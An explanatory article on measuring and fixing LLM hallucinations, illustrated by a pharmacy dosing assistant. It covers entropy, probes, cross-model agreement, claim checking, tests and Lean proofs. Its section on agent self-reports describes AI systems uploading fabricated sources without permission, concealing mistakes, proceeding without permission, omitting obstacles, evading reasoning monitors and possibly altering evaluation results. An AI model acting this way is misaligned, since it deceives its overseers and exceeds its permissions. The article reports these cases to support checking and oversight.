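The usual measure is again AUC, here the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a random right one. AUC doesn't show how much checking a detector would require, so researchers often also report the share of errors the detector catches when it wrongly flags 10% of the right answers. If that share were 70% in the pharmacy's test, the detector would flag 70 of the 100 wrong answers and 85 of the 850 right ones. A pharmacist would have to check 155 answers, more than half of them correct, and 30 errors would still be missed.

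A high AUC can also come from a badly built test. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets, four of which put both a correct answer and a false one into the prompt. On one of these four, a program that only compared the wording of the answers reached an AUC of 0.98 without access to the model, so a detector with a similar score there may not have measured the model's doubt.

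### The probabilities of the words

Detectors can use a model's token probabilities with almost no extra computation because the model calculates them anyway, but the provider has to disclose them. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers look more doubtful. Five tokens at 90% each give 59%, and twenty give 12%. Detectors usually correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives both answers the same score.

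The harder problem is that these probabilities mix doubt about wording with doubt about fact. Suppose the assistant is certain that a dose is 250 mg twice a day but could phrase it in three ways, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. On another question it has only one phrasing but wavers between two doses, at 60% and 40%. The standard measure of spread is entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

This gives 1.08 for the first question and 0.67 for the second. A detector based on it would flag for the pharmacist the answer in which the assistant has high confidence.

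Short answers leave less room for different wordings. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found that token entropy had an AUC of 0.84 on short trivia answers from Llama-3.3-70B, but 0.71 on the model's long factual answers. A pharmacy with access to the probabilities should therefore look only at the tokens that state the dose.

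When a model writes out its reasoning, a higher probability for its final answer can even mean that the answer is more likely to be wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights that can run with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, a higher probability for the final answer predicted that it was right, but with reasoning, the same model gave higher probabilities to wrong answers. Before using these probabilities, the pharmacy should check on marked questions whether higher ones predict right or wrong answers.

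### Agreement among repeated answers

A program can ask a model the same question several times and compare the meanings of the answers rather than their wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes the best-known version, which samples ten answers at a temperature of 1. A language model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to "What is the capital of France?"

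The program then calculates the entropy of the groups. Suppose seven of the assistant's ten answers give 250 mg, two give 500 mg and one gives 125 mg:

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The semantic entropy of ten answers ranges from 0 nats if they all agree to 2.30 nats if they all differ.

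This calculation uses only counts, so it works for a model whose owner provides only text. The standard version weights each answer by its probability and performs about equally well. Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without the grouping and 0.698 for the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. Those models are now old, but in the 2026 audit of Apple's model, agreement among five answers also beat the best signal from a single answer, by 0.19 on trivia and 0.11 on mathematics.

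The grouping can go wrong. For a question about when a television service was launched, Farquhar and colleagues' program put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, and so wrongly reported doubt. The pharmacy would need its own rule for what counts as the same answer, such as requiring the same dose, frequency and route.

The main drawback is the computation needed to generate ten answers and compare them. In a simulation in Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), stopping once a consensus had formed cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without increasing the error rate. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) offers a Bayesian way to estimate semantic entropy with less computation. The two-answer check in the *Nature* experiment on scoring rules is the simplest form of comparing answers.

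Long answers need extra steps, because ten paragraphs about one medicine may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split each passage into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and asked those questions repeatedly. Detection also gets harder as errors accumulate. Chakrabarti's *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examined runs of consecutive false claims in long answers from four small Qwen3 models. Later claims in a run outnumbered first claims by nearly four to one, but their semantic entropy was about 30% lower. For example, if the assistant invents a tablet strength and then uses it to work out how many tablets to give, it may seem quite certain of the number of tablets.

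### Probes that read the model's activations

Activations are the lists of numbers that a model's layers pass to one another. A probe is a small classifier that takes one such list, h, multiplies each entry by a fitted weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability that the answer is wrong:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Engineers fit the probe's parameters, w and b, to answers already marked right or wrong. After that, the probe adds very little computation because the model calculates its activations anyway. But it requires access to those activations, which in practice means using an open-weight model or getting the provider's cooperation.

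Obeso and colleagues built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, labelled such details in the models' long answers as supported or unsupported. The probe learned to score every token, and each detail takes the score of its most suspicious token, since in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. An enhanced version also trained small additions to the model's own layers. The table gives the AUC for Llama-3.3-70B:

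| Test | Semantic entropy | Probe | Enhanced probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (not used in training) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Mathematics (not used in training) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The medical and mathematical results are good evidence that the probes learned something that applies beyond their training topics. But even the enhanced probe caught only about 70% of invented details in long answers at a false alarm rate of 10%. When the researchers used a probe to stop models from answering doubtful factual questions, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the right answers.

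Errors in the labels also limit the probe. In a check with planted errors, the labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. A probe for invented details may also overlook a real detail in the wrong place. For example, "500 mg" is a real dose of many medicines, so the probe may not flag it when the assistant gives it for the wrong one.

Other studies found more mixed results for probes on unfamiliar material. In Farquhar and colleagues' study, a simple probe did worse when it was trained on questions from a different dataset than the one used to test it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that two kinds of probe scored 0.91 on one dataset of freely written answers. On RAGTruth, which tests whether an answer is faithful to a document supplied with the question, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

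*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth, which seems to contradict Hussain and Kantarcioglu's result. One likely reason is that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a sample of 500 RAGTruth answers and kept a fifth of them for testing, while *Grounding Probes* trained on the dataset's own training section. However, the labels in the dataset's training and test sections follow the same annotation rules, so the probes may have partly learned those rules. The pharmacy would have to test any probe on its own marked answers, including some about medicines left out of the probe's training.

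In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), measures based on output probabilities beat probes in all six models with more than 410 million weights, though the largest had only about 7 billion. The probes did offer an early warning. In models with more than about a billion weights, their signal was strongest before the first word of the answer, although the difference was statistically clear in only two of them. An assistant with such a probe could pass a question to a pharmacist before showing the nurse any dose.

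### Errors that a model repeats every time

If the assistant learned an outdated dose of 500 mg from its training data and gives it in all ten answers, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for a correct dose that the assistant knows well. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They state that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

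Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They took each model's answer at temperature zero and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If all 16 had the same meaning and were wrong, they classed the error as self-consistent. They then tested detectors separately on these errors and on the ones that varied. The AUCs below are for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

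| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy goes from second best to worse than guessing on repeated errors, because an error that never varies has the lowest possible entropy. No right answer can look less doubtful, and any right answer that varies a little looks more doubtful. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors. Probes' scores fell less, so activations must contain some information that the repeated answers don't.

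Bigger models don't solve the problem. In nine models with 1 to 72 billion weights, the errors that varied became much rarer as size increased, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. This kind of test therefore misses a larger share of the errors that bigger models make.

Reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. If six of the assistant's answers are wrong, five saying 500 mg and one saying 50 mg, then 10 of the 15 pairs match, or 67%. Turning on reasoning in two Qwen3 models raised this figure in all ten comparisons, for example from 30% to 49% for the larger model on a set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which the models were right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average. An assistant that reasons will make fewer mistakes,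 but asking it the same question again is less likely to expose the ones it does make.

On very hard questions, a model's answers can agree with each other and still often be wrong. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that members of a university course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a much smaller test of the newer Claude Opus 4.7, the figure was 36%. Some of the answer keys may have been wrong. The pharmacy can expect a lower rate because its questions are easier for its assistant, but it has to measure that rate itself.

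Confident errors may be no more fragile than confident correct answers, in which case a small disturbance would not reveal them. Okutomi (2026) tested this in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*. GPT-4.1-mini answered 532 yes-or-no questions, and Okutomi picked 40 that it got confidently right and 40 that it got confidently wrong. Okutomi then ran these questions through three open models, added slight random noise to the numbers that represent the text, and measured how far the activations moved. They moved about equally far for both groups. Rewording some of the questions made no clear difference either.

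This was a small workshop study that took its errors from one model and its activations from others, so it is weak evidence about what happens inside any single model when it errs. Still, it does not support the idea that a confident error is easy to dislodge.

### Agreement between different models

If the assistant repeats its own errors, the next step is to ask another company's model and flag the answer when the two doses differ. This takes only one extra answer and no access to either model's internals. In a somewhat encouraging result, Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time.

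*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. It compares 71 models on one large set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first set, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

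These results are compatible with Tan and colleagues' because Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong. The pharmacy needs to know how often the second model is also wrong when the assistant is, and how often it then gives the same wrong dose. If the second model is wrong on 10% of questions, independently of the assistant, and picks at random among three wrong doses, about three of the assistant's 100 errors would pass the check. But if the questions the assistant gets wrong are also hard for the second model, it might get 40 of those 100 wrong. If it gave the same wrong dose on 60% of those 40, 24 errors would pass.

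Simple agreement is a poor guide to whether two models are independent, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 four-option questions right. Both are right on 860 and both are wrong on 60, and they choose the same wrong option on 50 of those 60, so they agree on 91% of the questions. Two independent models of the same accuracy would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓, or 81.3%. CAPA is (0.910 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or 0.52, where 0 means independence and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses each model's probabilities for all the options instead of its single choice.

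By this measure, the mistakes of leading models became more similar as the models became more capable. Goel and colleagues also asked models to mark others' answers without an answer key, and every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Having a second model answer the question without seeing the assistant's dose is therefore safer than asking it whether that dose looks right.

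Adding more models doesn't remove shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

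A second model can also read the answers. Tan and colleagues fed one model's answers into another, trained a probe on the second model's activations and combined its score with the original probe's. On the repeated errors of Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.87. The probes in *Grounding Probes* use only the reading model's activations, so they work even when the model that wrote the answer is closed.

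### Choosing a signal by the available access

| What the pharmacy can obtain | What to use | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Repeated answers, grouped by dose, and an answer from another company's model | Several more answers |
| Token probabilities as well | The probabilities of the dose tokens, to decide which questions to repeat | Almost none for reading them |
| Activations as well | A probe trained on the pharmacy's own marked answers | Very little, after the labelling |

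When a pharmacy can see only the assistant's text, asking the same question several times will expose doses that the assistant is making up on the spot. Comparing its answer with one from the other company's model may expose some doses that it always gets wrong. Disagreement in either check is a good reason to call a pharmacist, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the dose is right. A pharmacy that can run its own open-weight model can also use a reader probe, even if the assistant is closed.

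Token probabilities are most useful for saving money. If the assistant answers in a few words without long reasoning, the pharmacy can repeat the questions whose dose tokens had a low probability instead of repeating every question. It should also repeat a random sample of the others, because an outdated dose may have a probability near 100%.

When activations are available, a probe is the best of these signals for detecting errors that the assistant repeats, and the only one that can give a warning before the answer appears. A probe fitted to one model's activations doesn't work on another's, so it needs new marked answers whenever the model changes. If both models learned the same outdated dose, even a reader probe may not flag it, and someone has to compare the dose with a current reference.

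## Checking answers against outside evidence

A pharmacist takes a few minutes to compare an answer with a reference book, which is too long to do for every question on the wards. Software can do much of this work if it has evidence from outside the model. It can check a dose against a document, a piece of code by running it, a theorem by using a formal proof, and a task the model carried out on a computer by examining the files the model left behind.

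### Splitting an answer into claims

An answer several sentences long can be mostly right but contain one dangerous error. Checkers therefore split the answer into single claims, find a source for each and judge whether the source supports the claim. Suppose a nurse asks about pain relief for the 20 kg child from the earlier examples, and the assistant replies: "Give 300 mg up to four times a day, at least four hours apart. For severe pain, the dose can be doubled (Children's Dosing Guide 2026, page 14)."

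In this example the guide exists, and page 14 covers the right medicine.

| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Page 14 of the guide | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A 20 kg child can take 300 mg per dose | 15 mg per kilogram, which makes 300 mg | Supported |
| The child can have up to four doses a day | Up to four doses in 24 hours | Supported |
| Doses must be at least four hours apart | At least four hours apart | Supported |
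| With severe pain, the child can take 600 mg per dose | No mention of severe pain | Unsupported |

Three of the four claims pass and the citation is real, but a nurse who acted on the last claim would give a double dose. The pharmacy should therefore reject the whole answer if any claim about a dose fails, instead of scoring it 75%.

A contradicted claim is more serious than an unsupported one, which may still be true because another source may support it. If page 14 also sets a daily limit of 60 mg per kilogram, this child can have 1,200 mg a day, and four doses of 600 mg come to twice that. Searching for "severe pain" would find nothing, so a checker would also have to do the arithmetic to find the contradiction.

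The rewriting of claims in the left-hand column also affects the check. Searching for "The dose can be doubled" would be useless because the sentence names no medicine, patient or number. If the checker shortened another claim to "the dose is 300 mg", it would omit the child's weight and turn a true claim into one that is false for most children.

Min and colleagues introduced an influential version of this method in 2023 with FActScore, which measures the share of a text's small claims that a reference source supports. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims with Google searches instead. According to *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a model in SAFE writes a search query for a claim, reads the snippets that come back, and uses them to write another query. After five such steps, it decides whether the results support the claim.

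Because SAFE judges claims from snippets, it can reject a true claim when the evidence is in a table or footnote that the snippet leaves out, or accept a false one when the snippet is ambiguous. Dosing guides put much of their information in tables and footnotes, so a pharmacy's checker has to read the full page.

### A real citation for an unsupported claim

HalluHard tests whether models' claims match the sources they cite. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 about programming. After each of the tested model's first two replies, another model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The questions come with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

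Outside programming, the checking works as follows:

1. A model extracts claims from the replies, together with their citations.
2. A planning model searches the web for each claim, for up to five rounds, and stops early if it has enough evidence.
3. The program opens the full text of the most promising sources, including PDFs, and selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant passages.
4. A judging model decides whether the cited source is real and correctly cited, and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model that can run its own web searches takes over.

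Fan and colleagues call a claim a hallucination if it fails on either count. This definition covers more than plausible false statements, because a true claim with an invented citation also fails. A model without web search has to cite from memory, so a very high failure rate doesn't mean that nearly everything it wrote was false.

The table gives the results for research questions as percentages of the claims checked. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the share of claims that passed the reference check but failed the content check.

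| Model | Reference failed | Content failed | Either failed | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1 | 73.8 | 75.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning, with search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 46.2 |

Web search greatly reduced both reference failures and content failures for Claude Opus 4.5, but content failures were still four times as common. For GPT-5.2, search removed most of the bad references but left the share of unsupported claims with a real source almost unchanged. Checking only that each cited source existed would have caught less than a quarter of Claude's remaining failures and about an eighth of GPT-5.2's.

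Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles are common on the web, but the details of a paper usually appear only in its full text. The tested models also couldn't open PDFs from their search results, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, so part of Claude's advantage may come from citing sources that were easier to read.

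The results for medical guidelines were similar. With search, the share of failed claims fell from 85.6% to 29.2% for Claude and from 74.0% to 48.8% for GPT-5.2. Both models are now out of date, but the figures still show that a working citation can be poor evidence for the claim attached to it.

Search works much better when a question needs only one fact. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. A long answer makes more claims, and any of them can be wrong. If each of four claims has a 5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, about 19% of answers contain at least one that is unsupported.

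Errors also carry over from one turn to the next, because the model's input includes its own earlier replies. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. The pharmacy should check each reply before the nurse asks a follow-up question, and start a new conversation when a check fails.

Answers still need to be checked when the model is given the right document in advance. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models frequently added unsupported information or contradicted the text, even when given relevant text. The pharmacy therefore still has to compare the answer with page 14 if it attaches that page to the nurse's question.

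Answers about rare medicines need the closest checking. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about papers and artworks, some real but obscure and others invented. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to give wrong answers about the obscure ones, perhaps because they had seen traces of the real items in training. An assistant that correctly refuses to give a dose for an invented medicine may therefore still make up a dose for a rare one.

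### Errors in the checking

To test the HalluHard checker, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students spend about ten hours judging more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts. The HalluHard checker agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE.

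The gap between HalluHard and SAFE is about seven claims, all from the same ten answers, which is modest evidence that reading the full text helps. The gap between HalluHard and the OpenAI model is only about four claims, so the better argument for HalluHard's checker is that it cost about a third as much.

If the pharmacy's 950 answers contained four claims each, a checker that disagreed with people on 12.1% of claims would give about 460 verdicts that people would dispute. Doses are probably easier to check than research findings, but the pharmacists should measure the disagreement rate on a sample, as with any model that grades answers. They should also check claims without citations. HalluHard extracts only cited claims, so a checker that copied it would skip any dose the assistant gave without a source.

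The choice of sources matters as much as the judging. A checker that uses an old edition of the dosing guide will approve an old dose. On the open web, the model may have written the source itself. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures* describes incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which AI systems fabricated information and uploaded files to the internet without permission so that they could cite them. Such a citation leads to a real page that supports the claim, but it is worthless as evidence because the model wrote the page. The pharmacy can avoid both problems by limiting its checker to a short list of current references that pharmacists have approved.

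### Running the calculation or the code

A computer can check some claims by calculation, without consulting a document. The assistant got 300 mg by multiplying 15 mg per kilogram by 20 kilograms, and a calculator program can repeat that multiplication. But repeating it doesn't show whether 15 and 20 were the right numbers. If the nurse entered the child's weight as 44, in pounds, and the assistant read it as kilograms, the calculator would confirm a dose of 660 mg. The checker therefore has to take the dose per kilogram from the guide and the weight, with its unit, from the patient's record.

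For the programming questions in HalluHard, Fan and colleagues looked for packages and functions that don't exist, such as "read_jsonl" in pandas, a Python library for data. Running the code can expose such errors. They used a model with web search to judge each reply as a whole, and counted it as a failure if it contained at least one. Giving GPT-5.2 web search cut its failures from 32.2% of replies to 15.8%, but Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with search (29.0%) than without it (25.7%).

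A Python program that calls a function that doesn't exist normally stops with an error message when it reaches that line. The error can stay hidden if the line runs only in unusual cases, such as when a patient has kidney disease. Programmers therefore write unit tests, which run a small part of a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers.

A program can pass all its tests and still be wrong. Suppose a model writes a dose calculator for a medicine given at 15 mg per kilogram, with a maximum of 1,000 mg per dose, and forgets the maximum:

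| Patient's weight | Correct dose | Program's dose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 150 mg | 150 mg | Pass |
| 20 kg | 300 mg | 300 mg | Pass |
| 80 kg | 1,000 mg | 1,200 mg | Fail |

With only the first two rows as tests, the program scores 100% and gives an overdose to every patient above about 67 kg. The tests that missed Cloudflare's leak in 2026 were also too weak, because they did not check the content of the answers.

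Better tests concentrate on the points where the rules change, such as weights just below and just above 67 kg. A program can also generate thousands of random weights and confirm that the dose never exceeds 1,000 mg and never falls as the weight rises. To check the tests, an engineer can remove the 1,000 mg limit from a correct version of the calculator and run them again. If they all still pass, they don't cover the limit.

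Some of the tests should stay hidden from the model that writes the code. A model that can read the expected results can write a program that returns 150 for 10 kg and 300 for 20 kg without calculating anything.

### Proof checkers

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, while tests cover only the ones somebody tried. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small core program, the kernel, checks whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. It accepts or rejects a proof on this basis alone, however confidently the argument is worded.

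The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, illustrates what such a proof can and can't settle. It concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers closely linked to the distribution of the primes. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi mentions a Lean proof that came via Claude.

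A proof in Lean settles whether the formal statement follows from the axioms. A person must still confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's main mathematical library contains a version that can be paraphrased like this:

Every zero of ζ(s) other than −2, −4, −6, … has real part ½.

In ordinary mathematics, the zeta function has no value at s = 1. Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one there. The condition that s is not 1 excludes this assigned value from the statement.

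Small changes can ruin a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Without the exception for the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the statement would be false, so nobody could prove it. It would be more dangerous to write "every zero with a real part greater than 1 has a real part of ½". The zeta function has no zeros in that region, so this statement is true and fairly easy to prove. Lean would accept the proof, even though it tells us nothing about the hypothesis.

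Readers also have to check the definitions that the statement uses, including the definition of ζ, and the axioms behind the proof. Lean lets authors add their own axioms and fill a gap with the word "sorry", which produces a warning. It can list every axiom that a proof depends on, so checking the axioms is quick. Reading one statement and its definitions takes far less time than reading a long proof line by line.

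The pharmacy could use the same method to prove that its calculator never returns more than 1,000 mg, whatever the patient's weight. But if the safe maximum is 500 mg, a valid proof of the 1,000 mg limit won't prevent dangerous doses.

### When an agent reports on its own work

AI agents are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a file editor. They usually finish with a summary of what they did, and the summary can be wrong even when the user has no reason to doubt it.

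OpenAI found several problems of this kind in 2026. The incidents in the Hindustan Times article included instructions to conceal mistakes in task summaries. OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, says that in testing the model sometimes went ahead without asking permission and did not accurately report what it had and hadn't done.

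GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November, still had a related weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) says they did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that this happened in two tests, with obstacles such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

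Checking a report claim by claim can miss an omission, because everything in the report may be true. Suppose the pharmacy asks an agent to copy the doses of 200 medicines from the new guide into the assistant's reference file. The agent reports: "I copied doses from the new guide into the file and ran the tests. All tests passed." A pharmacist should start from what the task required and look for evidence of each part:

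| Requirement | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Read every chapter of the guide | Log of opened files | One chapter, with 12 medicines, failed to open |
| Enter the new doses | The file before and after the task | 188 entries updated |
| Test the finished file | Test log | The tests covered 40 medicines, none from the missing chapter |
| Change nothing else | All other files before and after | No other changes |

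Both sentences of the agent's report are true, but 12 medicines may still have outdated doses. Some of those doses may be the same in both editions, so an entry the agent didn't change isn't necessarily wrong. Comparing each medicine in the finished file with the guide shows which doses are outdated. This is also the best check when the logs are incomplete, because the assistant will use the finished file, not the agent's account of it.

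The logs should come from software that the agent can't change. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI warns that a model doing AI research could alter evaluation results or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments, and that such work might look ordinary. Reading the model's written reasoning is a less dependable safeguard, because in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

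The pharmacy can also tell the agent to list every file it couldn't open and every step it skipped. OpenAI's experience with Codex suggests that such instructions help, but the pharmacist still needs to check the list against the logs, since the agent could leave something out of it too.

### Claims that outside evidence cannot settle

Good sources sometimes disagree. If one current guide allows 15 mg per kilogram and another allows 10, a 300 mg dose for the 20 kg child passes or fails depending on which guide the checker opens. The checker should search all the approved references and report any conflict. The pharmacists can then choose a rule for the whole hospital.

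A checker can only partly verify a forecast before release. If the assistant writes that a shortage of a medicine will end in March, the checker can confirm that the manufacturer predicted this, but nobody can know until March whether the prediction is right. The pharmacy can save such answers with their stated percentages and score them once the outcomes are known. This helps measure calibration but comes too late to help the nurse who asked.

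Many medical answers also contain a judgment, such as whether a strong painkiller is worth the risk of a fall for a frail patient. A source can show how large the benefit is and how often falls occur, but how to weigh them depends on the patient. A checker should therefore verify the figures and leave the recommendation to a clinician.

Missing caveats are the easiest problem to overlook, because claim-by-claim checking examines only what the answer contains. "Give 300 mg up to four times a day" can pass every check even if the child has liver disease and should have less. To catch some of these omissions, the program lists the warnings on the relevant page of the guide, compares them with the patient's record, and flags any that apply but are missing from the answer. The record must be complete, because the program can't flag the warning about liver disease if nobody has entered the condition.

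## Correcting a model that gives wrong answers

A checker can stop a wrong dose before a nurse sees it, but the assistant will probably give the same dose the next time someone asks. To prevent that, engineers have to change the model, its instructions or the material it works from. The right change depends on why the answer was wrong. New instructions can't supply a dose the assistant never learned, and more training data may not help much with a dose it has learned but fails to recall.

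### Sorting the errors by cause

Suppose the pharmacists have confirmed that the 100 wrong answers really are wrong. The engineers can then look for signs of each cause:

| Cause | Typical sign | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty software or chip | A second, trusted system gives the right dose | Repair the fault |
| Outdated data | The assistant keeps giving a dose from an old guide | Supply the current guide |
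| Missing fact | No wording of the question reliably produces the right dose | Supply a source |
| Failed recall | Most other wordings produce the right dose | Let the model reason first, or change the instructions |
| Shortcut | The dose stays the same when the patient's weight changes | Train on examples where the shortcut fails |
| Guessing | The assistant abstains once its instructions reward it | Reward abstention |

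An error can have more than one cause. An assistant that guesses a drug dose because it lacks the information needs a source for that dose, and also a reason to abstain when no source is available.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) suggest asking a question again in about ten wordings that add no hints, to tell whether the model lacks the fact or failed to recall it. They tried this on two small models, also varying the instructions and sampling settings. For 62% of the questions the models got wrong, at least one variation produced the right answer. For 36%, every variation produced a confident wrong answer. That share fell to 4% when one of the instructions invited the models to say "I don't know", so most of these persistent errors involved guessing.

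When there are only a few plausible doses, one right answer in ten tries is weak evidence that a model has learned the correct one. A model that picks at random among five doses has an 89% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. If the pharmacy requires at least six right answers out of ten, that model's chance of passing is 0.6%.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used a majority rule of this kind on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by having it continue the original article from just before the fact appeared. They tested recall by asking four questions about the fact without the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when answering without reasoning. The models stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less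 often.

These results suggest that when a strong model gets a published fact wrong, it has often learned the fact but failed to recall it. They are weaker evidence about errors on a hospital's own dosing rules, which may never have been on the web.

### Supplying a source with the question

When a fact is missing or outdated, the most direct remedy is to give the model the correct text along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A search program looks up the medicine in the current dosing guide and adds the relevant passages to the nurse's question, so the model predicts its answer from text that contains the dose. The pharmacists can correct an outdated dose by replacing a page of the guide, without changing the model's weights.

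In tests by Kim and colleagues, only methods that added outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of the errors that no rewording could fix. Even these methods corrected only about 20%, probably in part because the added material often lacked the missing fact. The pharmacy has an easier task because it knows which guide contains the answer. In HalluHard, web search greatly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's failed claims about medical guidelines.

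Retrieval can fail because the search misses the right page or because the assistant misreads it. Suppose 60 of the assistant's 100 errors come from missing or outdated doses. If the search finds the right page for 54 of them and the assistant reads it correctly nine times out of ten, retrieval corrects about 49 errors. The engineers should save the retrieved page with each answer so they can tell which step failed, because a better search program won't help an assistant that misreads the right page.

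Retrieval can also make correct answers wrong. If the search returns the adult page for a child's question in 2% of the 850 cases the assistant previously got right, it could cause 17 new errors. As in the painkiller study, an assistant with reference material may also fail to detect that a question lacks necessary information.

### Changing the instructions

Changing the prompt takes little effort and works best when the model has already learned the answer. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) found that it raised accuracy much more on these questions than on questions where the model lacked the fact. Letting a model reason before it answers can also help. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

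Instructions can also discourage guessing. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that required the model to state its confidence and gave it five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The prompt also set out a score of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". With these scores, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the answer is more than 70% likely to be right.

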